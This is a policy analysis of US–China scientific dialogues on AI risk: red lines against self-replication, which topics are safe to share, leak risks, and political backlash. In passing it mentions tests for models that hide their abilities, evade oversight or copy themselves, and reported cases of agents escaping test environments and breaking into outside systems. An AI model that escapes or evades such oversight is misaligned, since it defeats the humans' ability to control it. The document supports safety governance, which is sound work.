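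Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) gives the full text in both languages. The text is meant to record an agreement across the two languages, but the versions give different figures for what is at stake. The English version gives "trillions of dollars and millions of lives", while the Chinese gives hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. This looks like a translator's mistake, and it doesn't affect any of the demands.

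### How far the ban on self-replication travelled

The Beijing red line against AI systems copying themselves is the easiest one to trace, because few people outside AI safety discuss the idea.

In July 2024, four months after the Beijing meeting, Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Laboratory proposed red lines and "yellow lines", or warning levels, at the World AI Conference, China's main annual AI event. Two months later, the Venice signatories, who included two researchers from his laboratory, proposed early-warning thresholds. The laboratory and the dialogue may well have influenced each other.

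The laboratory and Concordia AI then published their joint risk framework in July 2025, with red lines and early-warning indicators for self-replication. An accompanying report tested 18 models against them. The framework also covers several other subjects from the Beijing statement, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical dangers, deception, and AI that improves AI without control. It adds manipulation of people and collusion between AI systems.

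This is the best evidence that a red line from a statement was put into practice. The link is plausible because three researchers from the laboratory and Concordia's chief executive, Brian Tse, have signed IDAIS statements. But Concordia AI compares the framework to those of AI developers in other countries, and those may have been the more direct model. The Venice signatories also said their own thresholds built on companies' existing voluntary policies.

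On 26 July 2025, the day after the Shanghai dialogue ended, CnAISDA held a session at the World AI Conference where Chinese companies' renewed safety commitments were released. Hinton, Bengio and Yao took part. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research academy under the industry ministry, promotes these commitments. Two CAICT staff, Wei Kai and Hu Naying, had just signed the scientists' statement.

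The companies nevertheless committed to much less than the scientists had asked for. They promised to prevent risks "in frontier fields" and to assess misuse in high-risk situations, but defined neither. Concordia AI found the published examples of companies' work fairly generic, and its account of the commitments includes no ban on self-replication. Companies must have settled the wording well before the dialogue, so two signatures that week could hardly have changed it. The ban can be traced only as far as one state-backed laboratory's voluntary framework.

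Xi Jinping has since made his first known reference to the risk of losing control of AI, in a speech at the 2026 World AI Conference. A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* on the conference doubts that he meant what AI safety researchers mean by it. An essay in the Party's main theory journal the day before the speech had treated human control more broadly, as preserving human judgement and power in a world full of AI. Someone who holds that view would worry about AI systems that copy themselves, but also about people relying on chatbots to think for them.

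The conference's closing text, Jiemian News' *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), calls for global emergency mechanisms and for joint action against terrorists who misuse AI. Both calls resemble IDAIS proposals, but they are general enough to have come from almost anywhere. In September 2026 China also released version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) describes a revised classification of risks, with recommendations on safeguards. These recommendations can draw attention to dangers but don't prohibit anything.

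### What happened to the other demands

No company or government is known to have adopted the request to spend a third of AI research budgets on safety, and the scientists themselves dropped the figure after the Beijing dialogue. China's Global AI Governance Action Plan, released at the 2025 World AI Conference, includes more investment in safety research but does not set a share of any budget. One speaker at a Concordia AI forum during the World AI Conference proposed a smaller share, 10%.

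Officials have been more receptive to the idea of a shutdown. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by MIRI, an American research institute that considers advanced AI extremely dangerous, quotes an official Chinese statement about keeping humanity's ability to press a "stop button" at critical moments. The Oxford signatories went further and wanted a legal duty to stop every copy of a system once it crossed a defined line.

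Incident reporting has come closest to adoption by governments. In September 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) described a proposed notification system for AI incidents that threaten national security. The Venice scientists had asked for incident reporting two years earlier, but as one duty of an international body that would also oversee registration and emergency plans. The two governments were discussing only warnings to each other. Crisis hotlines are also an old idea from nuclear diplomacy, so the resemblance is weak evidence that officials took the idea from the scientists.

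The scientists evidently don't think governments have met their demands. Hinton and Bengio joined a much broader appeal for binding red lines by 2026, whose other supporters include former heads of state and an OpenAI co-founder, according to CADE's *Global initiative calls for binding AI red lines by 2026*. In October 2026 they were among 400 scientists who asked for an international body to set containment standards for AI systems that can hack and keep a registry of serious incidents. The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for global AI oversight* links that letter to cases in which AI models escaped from weakly isolated test environments and broke into outside systems.

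Those cases also expose a gap in the Beijing statement. Whether an AI system crossed the line on cyberattacks depends on how independently it acted and whether the losses were "serious", and no institution is responsible for deciding either question.

### Who signed, and on whose behalf

One objection to the dialogues, that the signatories agreed before they arrived, has a good deal of truth in it. The organisers choose the guests, and several guests had warned about catastrophic AI risks for years. Prominent sceptics such as Yann LeCun are missing. LeCun, who also did not sign the October letter, blames the recent incidents on poor engineering and sees no threat to human existence in them. A "consensus" among invited guests can't show that AI scientists as a whole agree, or that anyone changed their mind at a meeting.

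Still, people who share a worry can disagree about what to do, and some of the demands would burden the signatories' own colleagues. Many leading Chinese companies release open-weight models, and the London signatories, including Yao and Zhang, asked for testing and possible delays before such releases. Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed a text that would give governments the means to block dangerous models. An outsider can learn more from these signatures than from a general expression of concern.

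The range of signatories has also widened. Eleven of the 32 Shanghai signatories had not signed before, including the two from CAICT, a co-founder of the Chinese start-up Stepfun, and Dan Hendrycks, an American safety researcher who also advises Elon Musk's company xAI. People from BAAI signed all three earlier statements, but none signed in Shanghai, the first meeting after the United States put BAAI on the Entity List. The organisers have given no reason for the change.

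Critics can also object that professors do not speak for their governments. The organisers don't claim that they do, but they take the text to people in power. On the second day in Beijing, the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads. In Venice they met policymakers and Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and in Shanghai they again met senior officials. The organisers report that officials in Beijing "expressed enthusiasm", though this may partly have been politeness.

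Some signatories are close enough to a government to blur the distinction. Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister from the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, has signed three times. CAICT advises the Chinese government on AI policy. A senior official of Singapore's digital regulator signed in Venice, so that meeting could count as Track 1.5 by the usual definition. The four available lists show no affiliations with the American government. The signatories therefore seem to have given the dialogues a clearer route to officials in Beijing than in Washington.

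Attendees also don't always sign the joint statement. Zhou Bowen attended the Shanghai dialogue, which his laboratory co-hosted, but he is not listed as a signatory. He heads a national standards group on AI safety and may prefer not to endorse a text that he could later have to turn into a standard or reject.

The statements bind nobody, as critics have complained. A signature by ByteDance's head of research didn't commit the company to spending a third of its AI budget on safety. Russell made a similar argument about industry promises in May 2024, when he called for strict government regulation and dismissed codes of conduct that companies write for themselves (University of Oxford, 2024). The signatories have responded by asking for enforcement by others, first through access to markets and later through a legal compact.

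Gardels's comparison with Pugwash offers a longer-term defence of the dialogues, since the Pugwash scientists had no power to bind anyone either. But governments later signed treaties that Pugwash could claim to have influenced, and the AI dialogues have no equivalent yet. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, says the Oxford and Beijing statements, among others, "informed" later official negotiations. This is a modest claim, since a negotiator can read a statement and adopt none of it.

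### Repeat signatories and joint work

Lasting contacts are easier to demonstrate than influence. Fifty-eight people signed at least one of the first four statements. Of these, 28 signed more than once and 14 signed at least three times. Only four of the 28 work for the Safe AI Forum or FAR.AI, so organisers signing their own statements account for little of the repeat signing. All four people from Chinese institutions who signed at Oxford signed at least two of the next three statements. The six Oxford signatories who never signed again all worked at Western or international institutions.

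The people who signed a statement did not necessarily attend the meeting in person. Hinton signed the statement from the March 2024 meeting in Beijing, but Concordia AI believes that his trip to Shanghai in July 2025 was his first visit to China. If Concordia is right, he must have joined the Beijing meeting remotely or signed from elsewhere.

Some of the signatories have also published together. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), which appeared in *Science* that May, warned of large-scale social harm, malicious use and an irreversible loss of human control. Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang and Xue Lan of Tsinghua were among the co-authors. The paper came out two months after the Beijing meeting, and a *Science* article usually takes longer than that to write and review, so the collaboration and the dialogue probably grew out of the same acquaintances.

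Contacts have continued between meetings. In March 2026 Heide led a Safe AI Forum delegation to Yao's college for a joint seminar on AI safety, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). During the 2025 World AI Conference, Concordia, Carnegie and several Oxford and Tsinghua centres held a private workshop on early warning and crisis coordination. Xue Lan and Robert Trager, who each lead one of the host centres, had both signed the Venice proposals on the same subject.

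Some of the same researchers also attend other meetings. Pan Xudong of Fudan University, who signed the Shanghai statement, took part in the May 2026 scientific exchange in Singapore that led to the *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026). Singapore organised the exchange to encourage more investment in safety research, and a researcher from Huawei also took part. Because these researchers now meet in several places, it is hard to tell which of their contacts would disappear if IDAIS stopped.

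## Choosing what can safely be discussed, from 2024

As scientists and former officials meet more often and discuss more technical detail, the chance grows that someone will teach a rival something. Samm Sacks, an American expert on Chinese technology, joined several unofficial AI discussions in Shanghai and Beijing in the summer of 2026. She says in KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) that people can talk more candidly about sensitive issues at such meetings. Organisers want this candour, but it also makes leaks possible.

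If an American engineer explains how her company caught a model hiding its abilities, a Chinese colleague could use the method to make his own models safer. He might also learn how the American model works, or simply that it can hide its abilities. Twelve days before the Geneva talks of May 2024, IAPS published a brief on Track II topics in which it tried to identify subjects that avoid this problem.

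### Two kinds of leak

IAPS worries about two dangers. "Proliferation" means spreading information about how to build AI with greater offensive or "dual-use" (both civilian and military) abilities. "Unintended capabilities disclosure" means revealing how advanced a country's offensive or dual-use AI is when its government wants to keep that secret.

Proliferation is hard to avoid because many safety methods also make models more useful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. This makes the model less likely to do harm, but also more useful to anyone, including a military, who wants it to follow instructions.

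Participants may reveal secrets deliberately, to build trust, or by accident. Listeners who learn that a company has started testing for a particular dangerous ability may conclude that its models are close to having it. If a delegation keeps bringing up AI-designed bioweapons, others may suspect that it has seen something alarming. A rival could use such clues to prepare against a strength or attack a weakness, and might act more boldly once it knew what it faced.

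It is less clear that leaks would speed up an AI race. IAPS cites two mathematical models of such races. In the older one, more information about rivals makes the race more dangerous, but in the newer one this happens only if a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning. Governments may also race harder when they overestimate a rival, and accurate information could then calm them. IAPS therefore considers national security a stronger reason for caution than the fear of a race.

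### The lower-risk topics

The brief groups its suggestions under seven themes and warns where each could become risky.

| Theme | Lower-risk topics | What would raise the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' practices | Lessons from risk assessments, outside audits and company safety frameworks | A model's design or training data; news of sudden extra precautions |
| National rules | One regulator or several; risks a country can handle alone | Dangerous abilities of unreleased models |
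| International rules | New institutions; what complying with a red line means | Experiments on unreleased models |
| Keeping dangerous AI from third countries | Norms for publishing research; possible joint institutions | How a company protects its models from theft |
| Routes to catastrophe | Published research on accidents and misuse | Problems found in private models |
| Technical safety methods | Interaction between AI systems; limiting their pursuit of power; detecting odd behaviour | Methods that also make models more useful |
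| Safety tests | Auditors' access and independence; tests for evading oversight | Tests for offensive abilities |

Most of these topics are on the list because people can discuss them using public information. For example, people don't need secret information to compare China's preference for a single AI regulator with the American preference for several.

Technical methods need further justification because they are worth discussing only in detail. IAPS chose three areas where progress is unlikely to make a model much more useful. Limiting a system's pursuit of money or influence may even make it worse at some tasks. Detecting odd behaviour can cause delays and false alarms. Research on how AI systems interact mostly concerns their effects on each other, as in the "flash crash" of 2010, when interacting algorithms disrupted financial markets. No developer can prevent such failures alone,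 so joint discussion is especially useful.

That last choice looks less safe now than in 2024. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise. A method for keeping groups of agents under control could plausibly also help someone coordinate them better.

Methods for preventing misuse raise a different problem, because the two countries disagree about what counts as misuse. A filter that blocks questions about making a pathogen could also block questions about Tiananmen. IAPS advises participants to consider this risk before sharing such methods, since China requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values". Western foundations would not want their grants to improve censorship.

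IAPS also concedes several times that participants would get more done if they weren't restricted to public information and could mention unreleased models. Under the restriction, a dialogue can become a discussion of papers that participants could have read on their own. The brief doesn't estimate how much secrecy is worth giving up for safety. It also doesn't cover spying on participants during the trip, which can happen even if the agenda is harmless.

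### Discussing a test without giving away the answers

For example, an organiser might apply this advice to a workshop on testing whether an AI model could copy itself to a server outside its developer's control. IAPS calls self-copying an "evasive" ability because it would help a system escape human oversight. Helping someone build a bioweapon would be an "offensive" ability.

The distinction matters because testers usually try to bring out the ability they are looking for, with carefully written instructions or extra training. Otherwise, a reassuring result might only mean that they hadn't tried hard enough. But instructions for getting a model to help with a bioweapon would also be useful to someone who wanted the weapon. Knowing how to make its own AI escape seems less useful to a country that wants to attack another.

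The participants could start by discussing who runs the test and how much access to the model that person needs. They could agree to simulate the outside world, so that if the model writes a fraudulent email to get a password, nobody receives it. They could also discuss how to allow for later improvements, since a model that fails today may succeed after more training or with better software around it. Finally, they could decide in advance which result should delay a release.

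Each team could then build its own version. No one would have to reveal the test questions, the instructions that brought out the behaviour, the scores or even which model they tested. Keeping the questions private also protects the test, because a developer who knew them could train a model to pass.

Some risk remains. If an engineer warns that models eventually notice they are in a simulation, she may reveal that her company has a model that does. Citing a published example would be safer. IAPS also acknowledges that work on testing whether AI can copy itself may help people build more capable agents of every kind.

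*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) is more cautious about tests. It covers joint research as well as conversation, and considers four risks: cooperation could advance AI everywhere, help a rival more than one's own country, expose other secrets such as weaknesses in a country's digital infrastructure, or let a partner sabotage the work. It concludes that shared tests and infrastructure are harder to cooperate on than common protocols or research on verification.

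Protocols are relatively safe to discuss because they mostly record what everyone already knows. Verification is also relatively safe because it checks a claim somebody has already made, such as how much computing power a developer used to train a model. But an inspector could learn about a data centre's security, and a partner could hide a flaw in the checking tool and later use it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in public and paying people to find flaws.

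They also describe an encouraging precedent from the early 1960s, when the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. American officials could explain the early locks without revealing much about the weapons, but few AI safety methods are so easy to separate from the system they protect.

Many of the people assessing these risks also want the dialogues to happen. Saad Siddiqui, a joint lead author, and his co-author Conor McGurk work for the Safe AI Forum, which runs IDAIS. IAPS thanks Siddiqui and the Forum's Fynn Heide for comments on its own brief. These assessments may be right, but a funder worried about leaks should also ask a security specialist who has no stake in the meetings.

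### The same words in two sets of documents

Discussing a safe topic can still produce no progress if the two sides mean different things by it. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, looked for common ground in 30 Chinese and 14 American documents collected in April 2024. These included regulations, technical standards, company white papers and reports on new models. The researchers left out international declarations because they wanted to see what each country tells its own people.

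Researchers read the documents line by line in the original languages and marked 241 Chinese and 189 American passages about a risk or a way of governing AI. They adapted their categories from a list developed at CSET, the Georgetown centre whose main funder was Open Philanthropy. Two authors independently rated the overlap in each category as strong, moderate or weak, and settled disagreements by discussion. They did not calculate how often coders agreed, so another team might rate some categories differently.

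They found strong overlap on only four subjects: telling users how a system works, making it reliable, using AI to improve safety, and consulting people outside government. These are also among the easiest subjects to agree on, since hardly anyone opposes making AI reliable. Dangerous capabilities, cybersecurity, outside audits and several kinds of testing showed moderate overlap. Areas of weak overlap included privacy, liability and risk assessments.

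Much of the moderate overlap hides differences in meaning.

| Term | Typical American use | Typical Chinese use |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Abilities that make a weapon easier to build than it would be without AI | Often a kind of forbidden content |
| Evaluation | Includes tests of what a model can help someone do | Mostly tests of what a model says, though this is changing |
| External audit | An independent check, desirable in itself | An option for companies that can't do the work themselves |
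| Registration | Depends on the computing power used in training | Depends on a service's power to sway the public |

CAICT, the industry ministry's research academy, put hazardous chemicals in the same group as gambling and pornography in its safety tests. Two delegations could therefore agree to "evaluate dangerous capabilities" and then run different tests. One might check that a model refuses to describe a poison, while the other checks whether it could help an amateur produce one. A model could pass the first test and fail the second if the amateur asked for help in small, innocent-looking steps. This ambiguity is a good argument for the glossaries that Brookings and Tsinghua compiled.

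The American half of the comparison is out of date. Executive branch documents supplied 161 of the 189 American passages, and many of these came from President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which has since been rescinded. Siddiqui and colleagues expect some continuity, for instance in technical standards, but their ratings can't be used as a guide to the Trump administration's views. Their warning about vocabulary is less dated. They also point out that the topics on which the two countries agree aren't necessarily the ones where dialogue would do the most good.

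Under the proposal, different groups would discuss different subjects. Governments would cover national security testing and how to keep advanced AI from non-state groups. Standards bodies would cover commercial product safety, and an industry association could involve Chinese companies in discussions about labelling AI-generated content. Track II dialogues would cover newer ideas, such as model registration, computing thresholds and the use of AI to test other AI.

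### What former negotiators expect

Siddiqui and colleagues studied what governments and companies had written, while Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat and a fellow at GovAI, asked people what they thought would work. He published the results in ChinaTalk shortly before the Trump–Xi summit of September 2026.

Seven of his experts were former American officials who had taken part in official talks with China under Obama, Trump or Biden. The other six worked on AI safety or took part in Track II dialogues. Each expert rated twelve possible topics for a government dialogue, some of them taken from Siddiqui and colleagues, from 1 to 5 for feasibility and for value. Feasibility meant the chance that official talks would lead to meaningful progress, and value meant the topic's importance in reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

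Both groups thought cooperation would be valuable, but the former officials rated only two topics above 50% for feasibility: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to fix weaknesses in open-source software. The Track II group was more hopeful about nearly every topic and considered them more urgent. Four topics scored highest on feasibility and value combined: chemical, biological, nuclear and similar threats from AI models; biosecurity controls on models; non-state actors; and nuclear risk.

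Thirteen people are too few to represent two professions, and all of them were Kimmel's own contacts or people referred to him. If one of the seven officials had changed a score from 2 to 4, the officials' average would have risen by almost 0.3 points, so the exact order of the topics means little. The difference between the groups is more interesting because it appeared on almost every topic.

Experience probably explains part of it. Kimmel lists failures that former officials would remember well. China suspended several dialogues after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022. When the US defense secretary tried to call on a crisis line during the 2023 spy balloon incident, the Chinese military did not connect the call. Officials who watched this happen have good reason to doubt that an AI hotline would work. The question was also about official talks, which they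 knew at first hand.

But experience of negotiating doesn't explain why the two groups differed on urgency. Years of frustrating talks might make a diplomat doubt that an agreement on bioweapons is possible, but they wouldn't change how dangerous the diplomat thinks bioweapons are. People who worry a lot about AI are more likely to work on AI safety, and those who think dialogue is hopeless are unlikely to keep attending dialogues. The Track II group may also know more about the technology, which would be a better reason for their sense of urgency. The groups are too small to separate these explanations.

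People who have worked in both official and Track II roles may be the best guides. Sarah Beran worked on China at the National Security Council under Biden and is the incoming president of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations. She told NPR, in a report carried by KPBS, that no subject is more important for the two countries to discuss than AI, but that it is also one of the most difficult because each side fears the other will use AI to hold it back. This is only one person's view, but it combines the Track II group's urgency with the officials' caution.

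### Misuse or loss of control

The Geneva talks showed how much the choice of topic matters. According to Singer and colleagues, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. Four attendees told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese side treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026).

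Two years later, Alvin Wang Graylin of the Asia Society found that much of this attitude remained. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), a collection of four experts' assessments, he reports that Chinese regulators still think mainly about controlling information. He expects proposals about loss of control to gain little support, but thinks joint action against people who misuse AI for cyber, biological or chemical attacks may do better. His evidence comes largely from unnamed contacts at one conference. These contacts also said China pays fairly little attention to such weapons, so misuse is a difficult subject too, though more promising than loss of control.

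Two of his co-contributors see more change than he does. Paul Triolo thinks Chinese discussion of safety has begun to include loss of control and national security risks. Kristy Loke, who also worked on the document comparison, notes that Xi now distinguishes risks "internal" to AI systems from "external" ones, which roughly matches the Western distinction between loss of control and misuse. Chinese scientists had been discussing loss of control at IDAIS and with Brookings for some time, but they don't set regulators' priorities.

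This creates an awkward choice for organisers. Tests for loss of control are among the safest technical subjects to share, but Chinese authorities seem less interested in them. Discussing misuse has better political prospects, but the details soon involve the offensive knowledge that both governments most want to protect. Even fixing open-source software, one of the former officials' two preferred topics, has this problem, because anyone who learns of a flaw before it is fixed can exploit it.

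One option is to discuss procedures for handling misuse. Participants could define a serious incident, decide when one country should warn the other, and agree on which details a warning can leave out. Bucknall and colleagues recommend work on a common definition. In Shanghai, Graylin heard a similar proposal modeled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed even though they expected to remain rivals. The US and Chinese governments now plan a channel for AI incidents, and Triolo told VOA that how long it lasts would depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

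Small working groups on these procedures are the strongest candidates for new funding. They fit both Kimmel's results and Graylin's observations, and they can work without disclosing much secret information. They could also build on the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, which Tech Policy Press credits with a 2026 report on AI risks from non-state actors. Each group should include someone who has negotiated with China, because AI specialists alone may overestimate what officials will accept.

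Scientists' meetings on verification and on tests for whether AI systems evade oversight also deserve support. They probably won't produce an official agreement soon, but Chinese thinking is changing, and these subjects give researchers technical problems to work on at fairly low risk. Funding only what Chinese regulators already like would neglect a danger that many of the scientists consider among the most serious.

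The case for another general meeting on reliable or transparent AI is weaker. The two countries already agree on much of this, and companies that sell abroad have their own reasons to pay for common standards. Nuclear risk did well in Kimmel's poll, but the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue already covers it, so a new group would need to explain what it could add.

Organisers could also use part of any grant for a debrief after each meeting. IAPS suggests this might help participants notice when a meeting has led them to overestimate the other side's abilities. Participants could also report anything they regretted saying. The debrief would take little more than an extra afternoon.

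## American suspicion of contacts with China, 2023 to 2026

Organisers can get into trouble for holding a US–China meeting even if they keep secrets out of it. Between 2023 and 2026, American journalists, officials and campaigners grew more suspicious of the donors behind AI safety work and of Chinese AI institutions. For most of the period, these were separate complaints made by different people, and neither had much to do with dialogues.

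### Open Philanthropy's network in Washington

In October 2023 Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of AI staff in the American government. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that Open Philanthropy had in effect created the year before, with nearly $3 million set aside for the first group of fellows. More than a dozen fellows were working in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks, including one with each of three senators who led on AI legislation.

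The article covered domestic policy and did not discuss China. Some critics thought Open Philanthropy was drawing Congress's attention away from present harms, such as biased or misleading AI systems, towards speculative ones. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, also feared that its experts would push for licences that only companies like OpenAI and Anthropic could easily obtain. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, replied that such rules would impose costs on those companies and spare smaller ones.

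A third complaint, about concealment, applies more easily to work on China. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought that paying fellows through Horizon looked like an attempt to hide the source of the money. Levine stressed that Open Philanthropy and Horizon were separate. In the case of the dialogues, the Safe AI Forum and IAPS may have reached their views independently, but both took Open Philanthropy's money, which is relevant to anyone who counts them as separate voices.

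Three years later, critics accused the same donors of harming American AI companies instead of helping them. The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* traced supporters of an American slowdown to Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. This student newspaper isn't always reliable about who runs the organizations it covers. It names Jaan Tallinn as the leader of the Future of Life Institute, but the institute's president is the physicist Max Tegmark.

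### BAAI and the Entity List

The US Commerce Department added BAAI, one of the dialogues' Chinese hosts, to its Entity List with effect from 25 March 2025 (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Additions to the Entity List*, 2025). The same rule added 11 other organisations, mostly parts of the Inspur computer group and makers of supercomputers.

The notice gives the same reason for listing BAAI and a company called Beijing Innovation Wisdom Technology. It accuses them of acquiring, or trying to acquire, American items to support China's military modernisation, and of developing large AI models and advanced chips for defence. It doesn't specify which of the two did what, and it presents no evidence. Their listed addresses are on the same floor of the same building, which may explain why officials treated them together.

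BAAI called the decision unjustified. According to *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List* (Cheng, 2025), an article in the state-run China Daily, it said that its research is public and that it takes part in international dialogues on AI safety. Neither point answers the accusation, because an institute can hold safety dialogues and also build models for an army, but outsiders can't check the accusation. BAAI may find it hard to get off the list, because the committee of government departments that decides these cases adds names by majority vote but removes them only by unanimous vote.

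The listing restricts organisers much less than its reputation suggests, because the Entity List is an export control. Anyone sending BAAI an item covered by American export rules now needs a licence, which officials refuse by default. The requirement also covers some products made outside the United States. The notice does not forbid anyone to meet BAAI's staff, invite them to a conference or pay for their flights. A cash grant does not count as an export, though a gift of American computers would.

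Sharing knowledge raises the difficult cases, because American export rules cover software and technical information as well as hardware, and explaining controlled information aloud to a foreigner can count as exporting it. Published information is exempt, and so is material presented at a conference open to the interested public, but a closed workshop does not qualify. An American could safely talk to someone from BAAI about a published paper on whether AI models can copy themselves. Handing over unpublished software used to run the test would probably need a licence, and explaining in detail how it works might need one too. General discussion of red lines or crisis hotlines involves no controlled technology.

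The export rules therefore don't explain why nobody from BAAI signed the Shanghai IDAIS statement four months later. The organisers or BAAI may have decided that appearing together was no longer worth the trouble. There are also more ordinary possible explanations, such as the move from Beijing to Shanghai, where another laboratory was co-host.

### The Human Rights Foundation's report

The next attack came from human rights campaigners and was about surveillance. The Human Rights Foundation's *HRF-Sponsored Research Reveals Western Funding Ties to China's State-Backed AI Labs* (2025) announced a study by Strategy Risks, a firm that researches companies' exposure to China. The study found that two Chinese laboratories, Zhejiang Lab and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, had written roughly 3,000 papers with overseas researchers since 2020. The institute is a different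 body from Shanghai AI Laboratory, which co-hosted the Shanghai IDAIS meeting.

The Shanghai institute's director is a senior scientist from the state company that built a policing system used for mass detention in Xinjiang. The institute's papers with foreign researchers acknowledge support from the US National Science Foundation 13 times, the National Institutes of Health three times and the Office of Naval Research once. In Britain, a $13 million public grant to the University of Bath listed Zhejiang Lab as a partner in research on recognising people by how they walk.

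These are public grants to universities, and the announcement names no dialogue or AI safety foundation. Some of its examples are also stronger than others. Research on recognising people by their walk has an obvious police use. The announcement includes medical imaging because its techniques "can be extended" to identifying people, but that is true of much of computer vision.

Two of its arguments do apply to dialogues. The Chinese laboratories are rarely the formal recipients of a grant, so a funder who checks only the recipient will not notice them. Such a funder will also miss a Chinese co-host chosen by a Western non-profit it pays. Strategy Risks also examined about 30 AI ethics centres and found only two that had publicly condemned Chinese abuses of AI between 2020 and 2025. Silence doesn't prove that a centre was protecting its Chinese contacts, but dialogue organisers have that reason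 to keep quiet if they need Chinese guests to return.

### Senator Sanders's panel

On 29 April 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont held a public discussion in the US Capitol on the existential threat of AI. The speakers were Tegmark, David Krueger of the Université de Montréal, Xue Lan of Tsinghua, and Zeng Yi, dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists* (2026), the event lasted about 75 minutes, and the two researchers in China joined online.

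It was an easy target because, a month earlier, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had presented a bill to halt construction of new AI data centres until Congress passed wider rules. Sanders's office said the bill was meant to slow AI down. Mark Warner, a Democratic senator, called it "idiocy" and warned that it would help China.

Bernie Sanders' plan to hold a discussion with Chinese AI experts drew criticism before the event took place. In Fox News' *Bernie Sanders plans schmooze with top Beijing AI experts ignites backlash*, Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, accepted that Americans should ask about child safety and lost jobs but objected to discussing them with "foreign adversaries". Representative Pat Harrigan pointed out that Beijing had just blocked Meta's purchase of Manus. He argued that China was keeping control of its own AI companies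 while Sanders gave it a say in how America handled the technology.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen also criticised the invitation. Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026) reported Sanders's answer that if Trump could sit down with Xi, leading scientists from the two countries could do the same. The reply has some merit, since Trump was due in Beijing within weeks and both governments were already hinting that they would discuss AI. But Sanders was giving foreign advisers an American audience for a domestic argument about data centres, which is different from a president negotiating for his country.

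The Chinese speakers' remarks were mild. Xue said it was inaccurate to describe the two countries as being in an AI race and preferred to speak of a worldwide race to build a safe and reliable model. He acknowledged the geopolitical rivalry and asked for "safe zones" where the two countries could still cooperate on safety, according to Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026). Tegmark criticized the habit of using China to excuse harmful products at home. He joked about a coalition ranging from Bernie Sanders to Steve Bannon, the right-wing strategist.

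Both sides used the event afterwards. *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026), from Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, presented it as a joint warning by scholars from the two countries. Senator Sanders cited the panel when he welcomed the coming summit in his office's *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*. He also asked the presidents to let top scientists share technical information and work on red lines.

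An elected senator ran the panel in public, so it was not a Track II dialogue. None of these accounts names a foundation that paid for it, and a livestream with guests on video would have cost little. But Xue had already taken part in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue and signed an IDAIS statement, and foundations paid for those meetings.

### From the panel to the Justice Department

Less than three weeks later, Sam Lyman opened the Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (2026) with the panel. Lyman had been chief speechwriter to Bessent at the Treasury and had earlier worked for a company that builds AI infrastructure. His institute campaigns for American leadership in computing.

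Lyman describes three kinds of foreign influence. Chinese and Russian state media publish stories about the cost of American data centres. Neville Roy Singham, an American businessman living in Shanghai, funds left-wing groups such as CodePink that oppose data centres and export controls. Foreign billionaires, chiefly Hansjörg Wyss of Switzerland and the British founder of the Oak Foundation, give to American groups, some of which signed a letter in December 2025 calling for a halt to new data centres. Congress was already interested in these donors. The House Ways and Means Committee's *Six Key Moments* (2026) reports on a February hearing that discussed the Swiss money. The committee's chairman wrote to two organisations in Singham's network the day before the hearing.

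Much of Lyman's material is on the public record, but his evidence of coordination is weak. He finds it suspicious that the Sanders bill appeared 107 days after the December letter. That is an ordinary interval between an open letter from more than 230 organisations and a bill from sympathetic politicians. He also claims that Xue criticised export controls in a Chinese television interview less than three months before the panel, but his own dates put the interview in February 2025, 14 months before it. He says Xue repeated that criticism at the Capitol, although nothing he quotes from the panel is about export controls. Lyman leaves open whether the three streams formally coordinate.

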